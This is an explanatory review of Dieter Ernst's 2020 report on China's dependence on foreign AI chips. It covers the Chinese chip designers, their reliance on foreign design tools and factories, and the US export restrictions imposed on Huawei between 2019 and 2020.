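# Dieter Ernst's report "Competing in Artificial Intelligence Chips: China's Challenge amid Technology War"

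## The report, its author and the terms it depends on

*Competing in Artificial Intelligence Chips: China's Challenge amid Technology War* is a 70-page report by the economist Dieter Ernst on whether China can secure its own supply of AI chips, the specialised processors that do machine-learning calculations. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), an independent think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, published it after peer review. The report is dated 30 March 2020 and is based on field research that Ernst did in 2019 in cooperation with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Ernst uses "technology war" to mean the conflict that the United States and China fight through restrictions on technology, investment and the exchange of knowledge.

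Ernst raises two opposite predictions about the American restrictions, that they would cripple China's AI industry or that they would drive it to race ahead alone. He then asks what realistic options China had for replacing the AI chips it bought from the United States. It could design and make its own or buy from suppliers in other countries.

Ernst's central argument in *Competing in Artificial Intelligence Chips* is that China has built its achievements in AI without a secure supply of advanced chips, which leaves them vulnerable to disruption from abroad. A Chinese company might run the best face-recognition service in the world on processors from California and still have no control over whether the next shipment arrived. To refute the argument, a critic would have to show that China could get good enough chips without American consent, or that AI depends on such chips less than Ernst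 supposes.

The trade publication EE Times, in *Debunking the Myth of China's AI Superiority* (2020), introduced Ernst's work as a challenge to the wide belief in the United States that China was building a lead in AI. Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, had already reported that Jeffrey Ding, a China specialist at Oxford, thought China's prowess was exaggerated and feared that the exaggeration would lead Washington into bad policy.

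### Ernst and his interviews

Ernst studied the economics of the electronics industry before he wrote about AI chips. He has a doctorate in economics from Bremen. According to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), he was previously a senior adviser to the OECD in Paris, research director of the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy and professor of international business at Copenhagen Business School. In 2020 he held fellowships at CIGI and at the East-West Center, a research institution in Honolulu. The EconBiz library catalogue lists his 1983 book on the global race in microelectronics, and *Competing in the electronics industry* (Ernst and O'Connor, 1992) covers the experience of newly industrialising economies.

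Ernst had reported China's dependence on imported chips years before 2020. In a 2015 study for the East-West Center, he estimated that at least 80 per cent of the semiconductors in China's electronics products were imported. In a later working paper for the center, he reported that domestic production met less than 13 per cent of Chinese demand. For both, he used policy documents and interviews with industry experts based in China, much the same method as in 2019. The CIGI report differed in its focus on AI and because a supplier country's government had by then begun to exploit the dependence.

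Interviews suit some of Ernst's questions better than others. People inside a company know which software it relies on and what its engineers find hard, but little of this appears in published statistics. Schneider (2020), reviewing the report in *Gap in AI chips between China and US may be larger*, writes that two of Ernst's contacts at consumer-oriented AI companies said researchers from public organisations did consulting work for them on the side. This is decent evidence that the practice occurred at two companies, but it cannot show how common it was, so Ernst's broader claim that Chinese universities and industry exchanged little knowledge needs other support.

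Forecasts are less reliable. Writing for the East-West Center on 16 June, Ernst (2020) reported that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, would need a decade to catch up with TSMC of Taiwan. He attributed the figure to "industry experts" but did not name them or give a method. Such estimates vary widely, partly because people are measuring different things. In ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), a study from a Washington think tank, one expert says Chinese firms are two generations behind, as they were five years earlier. Other analysts in the same study place a Huawei smartphone within 18 to 24 months of its competitors, and a commentator on chip-making machinery thinks the gap there might be five generations.

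Insiders also have interests that can shape what they say. TechCentral's *China is behind in AI chips* (2025) reported that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in June 2025 that his company's chips were a generation behind those of the United States. Five months later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told a London audience that the Chinese were "nanoseconds" behind. *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025) discusses his remark. Ren runs a company under sanctions and gains by looking unthreatening, while Huang wanted to sell to China and gained by making the ban on his best chips look futile. Ernst's contacts presumably had their own motives, and a start-up looking for investors would describe the gap differently from an institute looking for state money.

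The timing of the fieldwork also matters. Ernst had just returned from research in China's AI industry when EE Times (2019) published an interview with him on 23 May 2019, the week after the US government put Huawei under export restrictions. At least some of the people he met were therefore probably describing an industry that could still buy what it wanted. Tsinghua University may have steered him towards some informants over others, though a host would have wanted a more favourable verdict on Chinese chips than the one he gave.

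### Data, algorithms and computing power

In *Competing in Artificial Intelligence Chips*, Ernst describes data, algorithms and computing power as a "magic AI triangle". Data are the examples from which a system learns, algorithms are the procedures by which it learns, and computing power is the amount of calculation a developer can afford. Computing power depends on the performance of AI chips, which have to deliver more calculation for less money and less electricity. He also thinks that companies with the best chips have an advantage that compounds, since one improvement speeds the next.

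Earlier writing on China argued that researchers had already made the big discoveries in AI, that the remaining work was to apply them, and that the country with the most data would do this best. Ernst accepts part of this argument. In an April 2020 article for the South China Morning Post, *China may forge ahead of the US in AI chip race*, he wrote that data "arguably constitutes China's primary AI advantage", because Chinese companies faced fewer obstacles to collecting and using it. But he disputes the underlying assumption that China could always buy its chips on the world market. As long as that held, analysts comparing China with the United States could leave chips out, because both countries had access to the same ones. Once Washington could refuse a sale, chips became an American advantage.

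Chinese companies had prospered on the same assumption. In his June article, Ernst describes American AI as the product of constant exchange between universities, start-ups and projects funded by the Defense Department. In China, research stayed in the "ivory tower", while companies used foreign hardware to build applications for a huge home market and had little reason to invest in advanced research. Schneider quotes the report on an older cause of this separation, the "institutional heritage of the Soviet planning system", under which enterprises met production targets and left research to national institutes.

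Ding disputes the data argument more strongly than Ernst does. In an interview with McKinsey, he points out that data are always specific to an application, so having the most mobile phone users does not help build a self-driving car. If that is right, Ernst conceded too much about China's primary advantage. Schneider is equally doubtful that China's supply of cheap graduates to label data is an advantage, since a company anywhere can send that work abroad.

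Computing power also differs from data and algorithms in that a government can withhold it. *AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that datasets and general-purpose software are poor targets for export controls, so attention falls on the hardware. CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* uses the same triad of data, algorithms and computing power. Ernst's scheme was therefore fairly standard, but he applied it to a country that most people had discussed in terms of data.

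The triangle may be too narrow. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, divide the AI industry into eight layers, from raw materials and energy up to applications, and argue that policy makers fixate too narrowly on chips, cloud computing and models. They find the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors, China ahead in energy, and the two sides level in AI models. The findings on chips and models fit poorly with a strict reading of Ernst, because if leading-edge chips determined who built the best AI, the G7 countries and their partners should also lead in models.

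Chips still matter, though. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from another Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of computing power, even for American companies. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese laboratories still want more high-end chips but have reorganised their work around the scarcity. Among other drawbacks, their engineers have to spend time adapting models to domestic hardware. On this evidence, a chip shortage makes AI slower and more expensive to develop but does not prevent it, which is a milder effect than the word "indispensable" suggests.

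### One chip, from licence to factory

A chip, or semiconductor, is a tiny piece of "machine-crafted silicon" (Bown and Wang 2024), and every digital device from a toaster to a missile contains some. The general-purpose processor in a computer can do almost any task. An AI chip gives up some of that flexibility to do the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in machine learning quickly. CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* counts three types as AI chips: graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for images; field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture; and application-specific circuits built only for AI. Google's Tensor Processing Unit is an example of the last type. According to the OECD, chips of this type cost so much to develop that only the largest technology companies had put their own into use.

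CSET estimated in 2020 that a chip made with state-of-the-art technology was at least 10 times as cost-effective as a similar older one over a typical life of three years. Designing the chip for AI made it a further 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training, for a combined factor of 100 to 10,000. A country confined to old, general-purpose chips could in principle run the same calculations, but it would pay at least a hundred times as much.

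Training is the stage that builds a model. The system works through a large dataset, such as a collection of images, and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit. Inference is the use of the finished model on new material, as when a camera matches a face. CSET's *AI Chips* estimates that training a leading model in 2020 could take a month of computing and cost $100 million. A single inference takes a tiny fraction of that computing, but a popular service performs so many that the total is also large. A chip may therefore work well for inference but be of little use for training leading models. Schneider observes that Chinese start-ups mostly worked on inference.

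An AI chip designed at HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, at about the time of Ernst's fieldwork illustrates who contributes what. HiSilicon's engineers license chip IP, meaning ready-made design blocks and instruction sets, from a company such as Arm in Britain. *AI Chips Key Takeaways*, from MacroPolo, a think tank on China's economy, traces the architecture of most chips to a handful of American, British and Japanese licensors. HiSilicon adds its own circuits for AI calculations. Because a chip can have billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, the engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) tools. They describe in code what the chip should do, the software converts the description into a physical layout, and other programs check the layout for errors before the chip is manufactured.

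At this point HiSilicon has only a set of files, which it sends to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips others have designed. Like most design companies, HiSilicon owns no factory. TSMC made its most advanced chips, using a 7-nanometre process. The foundry uses light to print the pattern onto a disc of silicon, layer by layer, and specialist contractors then usually test and package the chips. MacroPolo attributes roughly 45 per cent of a chip's value to design, 45 per cent to fabrication and 10 per cent to assembly and packaging.

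"7-nanometre" names a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. A smaller number means denser and usually more efficient chips. The number is easy to misread as the width of a chip. An analyst quoted by ITIF speaks of "chips that are 28 nanometers wide", but a real chip is closer to the size of a fingernail. In 2020, CSET defined state-of-the-art chips as those at 16 nanometres or less, and the most advanced were at 5.

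The foundry has suppliers of its own. TSMC held about 70 per cent of the contract manufacturing market in 2018, by MacroPolo's figures, and the Dutch company ASML sold about 75 per cent of the machines that print circuits onto chips, at up to $120 million each. Bong and Chhem (2023) write that, to make chips at 5 nanometres or below, TSMC needs ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines as well as equipment and software from American companies, including Applied Materials, KLA and Synopsys. A chip designed in China and made in Taiwan thus depends on American technology at several points, even if Huawei buys no processors from American companies.

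Ernst's proposition therefore requires a distinction between designing a chip and fabricating it. Chinese engineers could design a chip equal to the best in the world and still not have one if no factory would make it. The distinction also applies to the "American" chips that China imported. American firms had designed most of them, but Ernst notes in June that the factories were in Taiwan.

### What an Entity List entry does

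The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may receive US technology only with a licence. If a listed company orders processors or EDA software from an American supplier, the supplier must get the department's approval before delivering. The same requirement can apply to information because, as Ernst points out, transferring knowledge to a foreign national may count as an export. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the 2019 restrictions effectively cut Huawei off from key American semiconductors.

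Entries on the list name organisations rather than countries, however. In spring 2020 an unlisted Chinese company could still order advanced American AI chips, although the department might add it to the list next. Ernst was therefore imprecise when he wrote in the South China Morning Post that the technology war "has blocked China's access to advanced chips from the Americans". In the abstract of the CIGI report he described that access as "abruptly disrupted", which is closer to the legal position.

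The listing also did not reliably stop foreign factories from making Huawei's chips, even when they used American machines. In May 2020 the Commerce Department tried to close that gap by extending the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US software or equipment. The CIGI report had come out two months earlier, and Ernst commented on the new rule in his June article.

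## China's AI chip designers: what they could and could not do

A refusal to sell chips does lasting harm only if the buyer has no good domestic substitute. Ernst attributes China's shortage of substitutes to differences in how the AI industry developed in China and the United States. Some steps in his explanation are better supported than others.

### Why Chinese companies did so little research

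In a passage that Schneider quotes, Ernst attributes the resilience of American AI, with its exchanges between universities, start-ups and defence projects, to an "informal, flexible, and undogmatic approach to innovation". Knowledge spread through networks of people, and rival ideas competed openly. Part of the American advantage also came from Chinese talent, since American companies hired the best graduates of the leading research universities, many of whom, Ernst notes, came from China. *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* (2019), from DigiChina, a project on Chinese technology policy now at Stanford, cites an estimate that almost three-quarters of the AI researchers China trained ended up abroad.

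Ernst writes in the report's abstract that some Chinese research is at the frontier, and that the problem was how little knowledge passed between the research institutes and industry. Schneider blames this on the Soviet legacy and also on the Cultural Revolution, which practically wiped out China's electrical engineers and left researchers in the 1980s decades behind.

DigiChina is more critical of the research itself. Chinese AI papers had much less citation impact than American and European ones, and most deep learning researchers could name only one significant recent contribution from a laboratory in China. That contribution, a 2015 training technique called residual networks, came from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. If DigiChina is right, closer ties between universities and companies would have helped less than Ernst thinks, because the universities had less to pass on.

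Cambricon, the most important start-up in what follows, is an exception to Ernst's finding that transfer from research to industry was lacking in China. According to Fortune (2025), the brothers Chen Tianshi and Chen Yunji spun it off in 2016 from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where both were researchers. One company cannot refute a claim about a whole system, but Cambricon shows that such transfer was possible.

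Easy access to foreign chips also gave Chinese companies an incentive to skip advanced research. A company that spent five years developing a processor would have lost customers to a rival that bought one from Nvidia and spent that time on its application. DigiChina cites a survey in which financial technology, services and surveillance drew a disproportionate share of AI investment, while investors largely ignored companies working on foundational components. The venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee, who thought AI had entered an "age of implementation", saw no harm in this.

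US restrictions probably sped up work on AI chips that Chinese companies had already begun. In April 2018 the US government moved to cut off the telecoms manufacturer ZTE from American components, which nearly destroyed it. Alibaba bought a chip designer that same month, Baidu announced an AI chip in July, and Huawei and Alibaba released AI processors in August and September 2019. This timing roughly fits the idea that Chinese companies neglected chip development while chips were easy to buy, and began to invest once buying became risky. But processors take more than a few weeks to develop, and Ernst observes that Beijing was pushing for self-reliance before the Trump administration's restrictions.

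### The designers in 2020

In June 2020 Ernst judged that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu could design sophisticated AI chips, and that a few start-ups were acquiring similar abilities. The table lists their main products. It draws on *China's Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI's Core* (2018), a survey by the Washington think tank New America, and *China's Bid To Lead Artificial Intelligence Chip Development within the Decade* (2020), a review of company data sheets by Gullett and Bleykhman for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. An "edge" server or device does its calculations near the user instead of in a distant data centre.

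| Designer | Chip | Purpose | Process node and manufacturer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei (HiSilicon) | Ascend 910, 2019 | Training in data centres | 7 nm, TSMC |
| Huawei (HiSilicon) | Ascend 310 | Edge servers | TSMC |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | Hanguang 800, 2019 | Cloud computing | 12 nm, manufacturer uncertain |
| Baidu | Kunlun, due 2020 | Data centres and self-driving vehicles | 14 nm, Samsung |
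| Cambricon | MLU270, 2019 | Cloud and edge computing | 16 nm, TSMC |
| Horizon Robotics | Sunrise | Face recognition in cameras | SMIC, like most Horizon chips |
| Horizon Robotics | Journey 1.0 | Driver assistance | TSMC |

HiSilicon designed only for Huawei's own products, so its engineers had a guaranteed customer and, in smartphones, a very large one. Gullett and Bleykhman found a Chinese designer competing with Apple and Qualcomm in that market. The Ascend 910 is harder to judge, because they could find no figures for its throughput or efficiency. Sources also disagree about its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic. Gullett and Bleykhman give 512 trillion operations per second, while the South China Morning Post's *Amid US restrictions, research points to new opportunities* gives 640 trillion.

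Alibaba entered chip design by acquiring C-Sky Microsystems of Hangzhou in April 2018, and in September it set up a chip subsidiary, T-Head (Pingtouge in Chinese). Ernst's report counts C-Sky among China's more promising AI chip designers. I-Connect007's *China Continues to Enhance AI Chip Self-Sufficiency* describes it as a supplier of chip IP for general-purpose processors, experience that is useful for AI chips but not specific to them. Alibaba's Hanguang 800 chip followed a year later. Gullett and Bleykhman name Samsung as its manufacturer, whereas New America had reported that all the leading Chinese designers had signed up with TSMC. Alibaba did not sell its cloud technology to others, so outsiders could not easily check its performance claims.

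Baidu announced its Kunlun chip in July 2018 but still had no significant commercial quantities of it that December. On paper, Kunlun could perform 260 trillion low-precision operations per second, about twice as many as Cambricon's MLU270. Baidu had meanwhile arranged with Intel and Nvidia to tune PaddlePaddle, its software framework for building AI models, to their processors, so that it would not have to rely on Kunlun alone.

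Cambricon was one of the AI chip unicorns, private start-ups worth a billion dollars or more, which Ernst assesses separately. It began with a processor for phones, drones and similar devices in 2016 and added server chips in 2018. Lenovo and the supercomputer maker Sugon built servers around its first server chip, the MLU100. EqualOcean reported that Cambricon's 2019 revenue nearly quadrupled to 444 million yuan ($63 million), while its net loss reached 1.18 billion yuan. Gullett and Bleykhman thought its cloud and edge chip sold less well than competitors' products.

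Horizon Robotics, founded by the former head of Baidu's AI unit, limited itself to chips for cameras and cars. DigiChina calls it the largest of the AI chip unicorns and notes that it had built its main processor architecture on a reconfigurable chip from Intel. DeePhi, another admired start-up, similarly depended on the American company Xilinx, which bought it in 2018. Some Chinese bloggers demanded to know why their government had not stopped the sale. Others answered that DeePhi could not have survived without Xilinx's chips.

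### Inference chips, share listings and HiSilicon's lead

Most of the start-ups made chips for inference, which Schneider says is much less technically demanding than training. A camera chip has to run one kind of finished model at low cost and without much heat. A training chip has to perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel for customers who keep inventing new models and who had written their software for Nvidia's processors. Gullett and Bleykhman add a manufacturing reason. A chip designed for a single application can beat a general-purpose one even when it is made on an older process node, and older nodes were cheaper and available in China.

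There was also demand. According to Schneider, China led the world in a few narrow types of surveillance chip. The start-up Enflame, which designed a training chip, was one exception to the pattern.

Schneider's review also gives a financial reason for the shortage of research. A company that wanted to list its shares in China needed three years of profits. Research costs money now and brings in revenue years later, if at all, so spending on it delayed a listing. American stock markets seemed closed to Chinese AI companies.

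The rule cannot have been that general. Despite its enormous loss, Cambricon applied in March 2020 to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, and its shares rose 230 per cent on their debut in July. It did not make an annual profit until 2025, so a strict three-year rule would have kept it off the market for more than its first decade. The rule may well have shaped decisions before 2020, but by the time Schneider's review appeared, Shanghai was already considering Cambricon's application.

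Schneider writes that industry experts considered HiSilicon the only Chinese company able to compete with the American leaders on equal terms in any type of AI chip. New America had reached the same conclusion in 2018, reasoning that no other Chinese company had enough design and engineering talent. This is compatible with Ernst's praise for Alibaba and Baidu, since designing a sophisticated chip is easier than releasing a competitive one every year with equally competitive software.

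Purchase records suggest that even HiSilicon was still far behind American chip designers. CSET identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records from 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of them, even though the Chinese military has stronger reasons than most buyers to avoid American chips. CSET found no orders for high-end chips designed by HiSilicon or its Chinese peers. However, public records leave out secret purchases, and HiSilicon did not sell its chips separately from Huawei's products.

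### The same companies since 2020

Cambricon no longer had Huawei as a key customer, and after listing on the stock market it made a loss every year through 2023. In December 2022 the US government put it on the Entity List. The Wire China's *Cambricon in the News* (2025) reports that the restrictions also covered ten subsidiaries and that the stated concern was support for China's military modernisation.

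Cambricon's business began to improve at the end of 2024. An analyst quoted in VnExpress' *From youth geniuses to tech founders* attributes this to work with ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which made Cambricon's chips more compatible with algorithms trained on Nvidia's. Revenue for the first half of 2025 was about 44 times that of a year earlier. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 doubled to 9.53 billion yuan, with a net profit of 3.71 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). On 30 June, Cambricon briefly became the first STAR Market company worth a trillion yuan, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Startup Cambricon Is First Star Market Stock to Hit* (2026).

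These results are less secure than they look. Peddie (2026), in *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand*, reports that one client, which Chinese media identify as ByteDance, supplied roughly 80 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025. Cambricon has not disclosed whether that proportion has changed. It aims for total revenue of at least 100 billion yuan from 2026 to 2028. If the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, it will end the year with about 13 billion and will need to average more than 40 billion in each of the next two years to reach its target. Investors also seem to have had doubts. Zheng (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*, notes that by 23 October the shares had fallen 37 per cent from their June high.

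It is hard to say how much of its growth Cambricon owes to the state, but direct subsidies appear to account for the smaller part. Cambricon's third-quarter report, *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), lists 123 million yuan in non-recurring government grants for the first nine months of the year, about 3 per cent of net profit. The state has done more by steering customers towards domestic chips. Fortune reported in August 2025 that the authorities were urging local agencies to use Chinese chips. *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, describes energy subsidies for data centres that use domestic chips, which consume more electricity for the same work. Peddie adds that Cambricon and Huawei are the only companies on the government's approved list for AI hardware purchases.

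Schneider had quoted an anonymous blogger, Youshu, who predicted this in 2020. Before the restrictions, private companies were happy with American suppliers, and state companies told their superiors that no good alternative existed. Afterwards, Chinese suppliers got the orders even when their products were mediocre, and the revenue paid for research. Cambricon fits that prediction well. It spent 1.23 billion yuan on research and development in the first nine months of 2026, 45 per cent more than a year earlier. This also supports Ernst's premise about incentives, since research grew once companies could no longer easily buy from American suppliers. But most of the spending presumably goes on the next product, not on the fundamental research he had in mind.

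Huawei has justified the experts' confidence in HiSilicon. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that the market researcher IDC put Huawei at 28 per cent of China's data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026, six points behind Nvidia. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu has since said its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, but he relied on the company's own data. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Huawei will have 62 per cent for the whole of 2026, Cambricon 14, and Baidu and Alibaba about 5 each, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. The bank and IDC evidently measure different things, so their figures do not show a sudden jump in Huawei's share.

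Huawei also does more than design chips. *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Hmaidi, 2024) describes it as the emerging leader of a national team that it wants to integrate from end to end. Its software is still unfinished. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) described running every AI model on Ascend chips as Huawei's goal.

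Baidu kept developing its Kunlun chips, but from 2023 it also planned to use Huawei's, which suggests that its own did not meet all its needs. Horizon kept designing chips for cars, and China Daily reported that it was in the top ten of a January 2026 ranking of Chinese AI companies. Cambricon was first.

Ernst's picture of separate worlds has held up less well. American Affairs describes an "increasingly symbiotic relationship" between the designers of China's AI hardware and the developers of its models, and ByteDance's work with Cambricon is one example. These ties are between companies, however, and don't show whether universities and industry have come closer. Wei (2025), a Tsinghua professor and vice-chairman of China's semiconductor association, still saw a shortfall in original, foundational innovation, even though Chinese engineering now rivalled that of the United States, Europe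 and Japan.

### The shift from manufacturing to architecture and packaging

Ernst did see an opening for newcomers. In the passage that Schneider quotes, he describes a "paradigm shift" in semiconductor innovation, away from manufacturing technology and towards architecture and packaging. Architecture is the arrangement of a chip's circuits and memory, which designers work out before manufacturing. Packaging happens afterwards, when engineers can mount several pieces of silicon so close together that they work almost as one.

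Gullett and Bleykhman explain why the shift favoured specialists. While general-purpose processors improved rapidly, a specialised chip was soon out of date and rarely repaid its cost. When that improvement slowed in the early 2010s, a clever design stayed useful for longer. Competition over design suited China better because manufacturing was its weakest area. MIT Technology Review's *China has never had a real chip industry* (December 2018) described the country as already having a head start in specialised AI chips.

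Sales in 2026 seem to support Ernst's argument. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports IDC's finding that accelerators other than GPUs overtook GPUs in China in the first half of the year, with 1.016 million units, and that Chinese companies dominated this group. However, Nvidia sells GPUs, so any obstacle to its sales raises the share of other accelerators, whatever the merits of their architecture. This accounts for part of the change. Huawei offers better evidence. Its founder told the *People's Daily* in 2025 that the company was making up for weaker chips with cluster computing, which links many chips to work on one task, according to TechCentral's *Huawei bets on brains over brawn in AI chip race*.

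Chip designers with good architectures still depend on manufacturers. SMIC makes Cambricon's best processors, and Taipei Times (2026) reported in February that about four out of five were unusable. Packaging is another bottleneck because modern AI chips need stacks of very fast memory mounted beside the processor. Peddie lists the supply and cost of that memory among the limits on Cambricon's growth.

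## Foreign design tools, licensed designs and factories, and the US restrictions on them

A company that designs AI chips needs design software, usually some licensed designs, and a factory to make the chips. In 2020 Chinese companies got the best of all three from abroad. Ernst's phrase "externally imposed supply disruptions" covers the loss of any of them. A designer can carry on for months after losing its software supplier, but after losing its factory it can sell only the chips it has in stock.

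### Design software

Synopsys and Cadence, both in California, and Mentor Graphics, which the German group Siemens bought in 2017, dominate the market for EDA tools. *Cutting Off Our Nose to Spite Our Face* (Fuller 2020) puts their combined share of world revenue in 2018 at about 73 per cent. Douglas Fuller, who studies the political economy of China's technology industry, wrote the paper for the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and drew heavily on anonymous interviews. He points out that the US could still restrict Mentor under German ownership because its technology was overwhelmingly American. One chip designer told him that Synopsys led in compiling, Cadence in layout and Mentor in verification. A newcomer would therefore have to match a different company at each of these stages.

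When a vendor of design software stops supplying a customer, the installed programs keep running, but updates and technical support end at once. Designers need these most when they move to a new process node, because transistors behave differently at each node and the software has to predict how a circuit will behave before anyone makes it. The big vendors work with the leading foundries while a node is still in development, so their tools are ready early. Even with this help, only 14 per cent of new chips work the first time, according to a Siemens figure reported by the market researcher TrendForce.

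Customers can lawfully use the tools until their licences run out. Fuller (2021), in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, cites an industry source who said in December 2019 that Huawei's contracts lasted one year and that the Commerce Department had rejected all the vendors' applications to keep supplying it. Other designers said that contract lengths varied. Most of the tools check a licence key online, so a customer who wanted to continue after that would have to hack the key or get a new one under another name. A representative of a small foreign vendor told Fuller that at least one company on the Entity List had already set up a shell company to do this. Fuller adds that Huawei tried to use the chip maker STMicroelectronics' licences under the label of joint development, which the licences clearly forbid.

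The best Chinese substitute in 2020 was Huada Empyrean, a subsidiary of a state-owned company. Its tools covered the whole design process for some analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound. It also had tools for chips that drive flat-panel displays. No Chinese vendor had a complete set of tools for digital chips, which include AI processors. Local vendors sold $77 million worth of EDA tools in 2019, a tenth of the Chinese market. Together they employed about 300 development engineers, while Synopsys had more than 5,000. Foreign vendors employed another 1,500 in China. A Chinese company might hope to hire them, but Fuller found that the best software engineers preferred the salaries at Tencent and Alibaba.

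### Licensed designs

Arm had about 45 per cent of the world market for chip IP when Fuller wrote, Synopsys 20 per cent and Cadence 5 per cent. Under a ban on dealing with Synopsys and Cadence, a Chinese designer would therefore lose some ready-made circuits as well as its design software.

Licensors deliver chip IP as files. A designer who already has the files can keep using them for as long as the contract allows, so a cut-off first affects the designer when the licensor releases a better version. It was also less certain that the US government could order a cut-off, because US export rules apply to foreign technology only if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content or is the direct product of certain American technology. For a British company such as Arm, whether the rules applied could vary from one design to the next, depending on where its engineers had done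 the work.

Ernst's argument about vulnerability is weaker for licensed designs than for design tools or factories, at least for AI chips. Arm's designs mostly serve as general-purpose processors, which run a phone or manage the work of a server. HiSilicon and Cambricon designed their own circuits for AI calculations. Alibaba's C-Sky was also already selling Chinese general-purpose designs that could partly replace Arm's. Switching to them would have been slow, mainly because programs built for one instruction set must be rebuilt to run on another.

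### Factories and the machines inside them

When a foundry turns a customer away, the customer's supply of new chips stops at once. The customer cannot send the same files to another foundry, because its engineers have fitted the design to one foundry's process. Only TSMC and Samsung offered the most advanced nodes, and both used American equipment.

Stockpiled chips can reduce the effect of the restrictions for a time. Huawei ordered more than $10 billion worth of chips from TSMC in 2019 and rushed through more orders in 2020. Fuller thought Huawei's supply of some chips might last 18 months from September 2020.

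The substitute within China was SMIC. By early 2021 its most advanced process in mass production was 14 nanometres, and Fuller expected it to reach 15,000 wafers a month on that process during the year. A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a foundry prints many chips at once. TSMC could already handle 120,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and 50,000 at 5. SMIC was thus several nodes behind TSMC and had far less capacity for the advanced processes an AI chip designer would need.

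SMIC's factories also relied on foreign machines. American companies earned 52 per cent of the world's revenue from chip-making equipment, according to Fuller, while Chinese suppliers received only 5 to 10 per cent of what chip makers in China spent on equipment in 2018. The largest Chinese supplier, NAURA, sold less than $300 million worth of semiconductor equipment that year, while Applied Materials, the American leader, had revenue of over $17 billion. If foreign suppliers withdraw, a factory cannot expand, but its existing machines keep working until they need parts or servicing. Fuller expected that the plant would then stop, or at best run much less efficiently.

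Fuller thought it more feasible to replace the American machines with Japanese ones than with Chinese ones. His interviewees thought Japanese companies could fill the gaps in about two years. Installing the machines and starting production would take up to 15 months more, so a foundry might have a line free of American equipment in a little over three years. A private industry study that Fuller heard about estimated four to six years. Either way, making chips below 7 nanometres would still require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. SMIC had ordered one, but the Dutch government, at Washington's request, neither approved nor refused the delivery.

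### The three steps against Huawei

The US government restricted Huawei in three steps. HiSilicon's Ascend 910, the training chip that TSMC made for it, shows what each one did.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List on 16 May 2019 (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). TSMC could keep making the Ascend 910, because the American content in a chip from Taiwan did not bring it under the rules. But the listing threatened the chip's successor, which HiSilicon would have to design after its EDA licences had expired. Fuller estimated that Huawei would not feel that effect for about two years.

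Fuller thinks the officials behind the policy drew the wrong lesson from ZTE's near-collapse in 2018. ZTE was weak at chip design, whereas Huawei had its own chip designer, HiSilicon. The officials also overlooked how much of the industry manufactured abroad. Huawei could legally buy even a chip designed by the American company Qualcomm if a factory in Taiwan made it.

The second step took effect on 15 May 2020. The new foreign direct product rule required a licence for a foreign-made chip if Huawei had designed it and the factory relied on equipment, including testing equipment, derived from certain American technology (Federal Register, 2020). The rule also covered the design itself if Huawei's engineers had produced it with American EDA software. TSMC could therefore accept no new orders for the Ascend 910 without a US licence. It could still deliver chips that were in production before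 15 May, but only until midnight on 14 September.

Ernst (2020), writing in June during the four-month grace period, called the rule a "significant extension of the exterritorial reach of US trade law". He said it targeted the chips in Huawei's 5G smartphones and base stations, but it also applied to Huawei's AI chips. Huawei could still have its own designs made in Taiwan when the report came out, so the disruption he had warned of became much worse afterwards.

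The May rule left a gap because it applied only to chips that Huawei had designed. If Huawei could no longer get the Ascend 910, it might fill its servers with processors designed by another company and made by TSMC. The third step, on 17 August 2020, closed this gap. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Tightens Export Restrictions on Huawei* explains that the controls now covered items "whether or not specifically designed by or for Huawei". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), a chip was covered if it would go into Huawei's equipment or if Huawei was a party to the sale. The bureau also added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the list, over half of them in cloud computing, a major use of AI chips.

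When it announced the change, the Commerce Department (2020) accused Huawei of working through third parties to obtain American technology. A supplier still broke the rules only if it knew that Huawei was involved, so Huawei might still evade them by using shell companies.

### How far SMIC was behind TSMC

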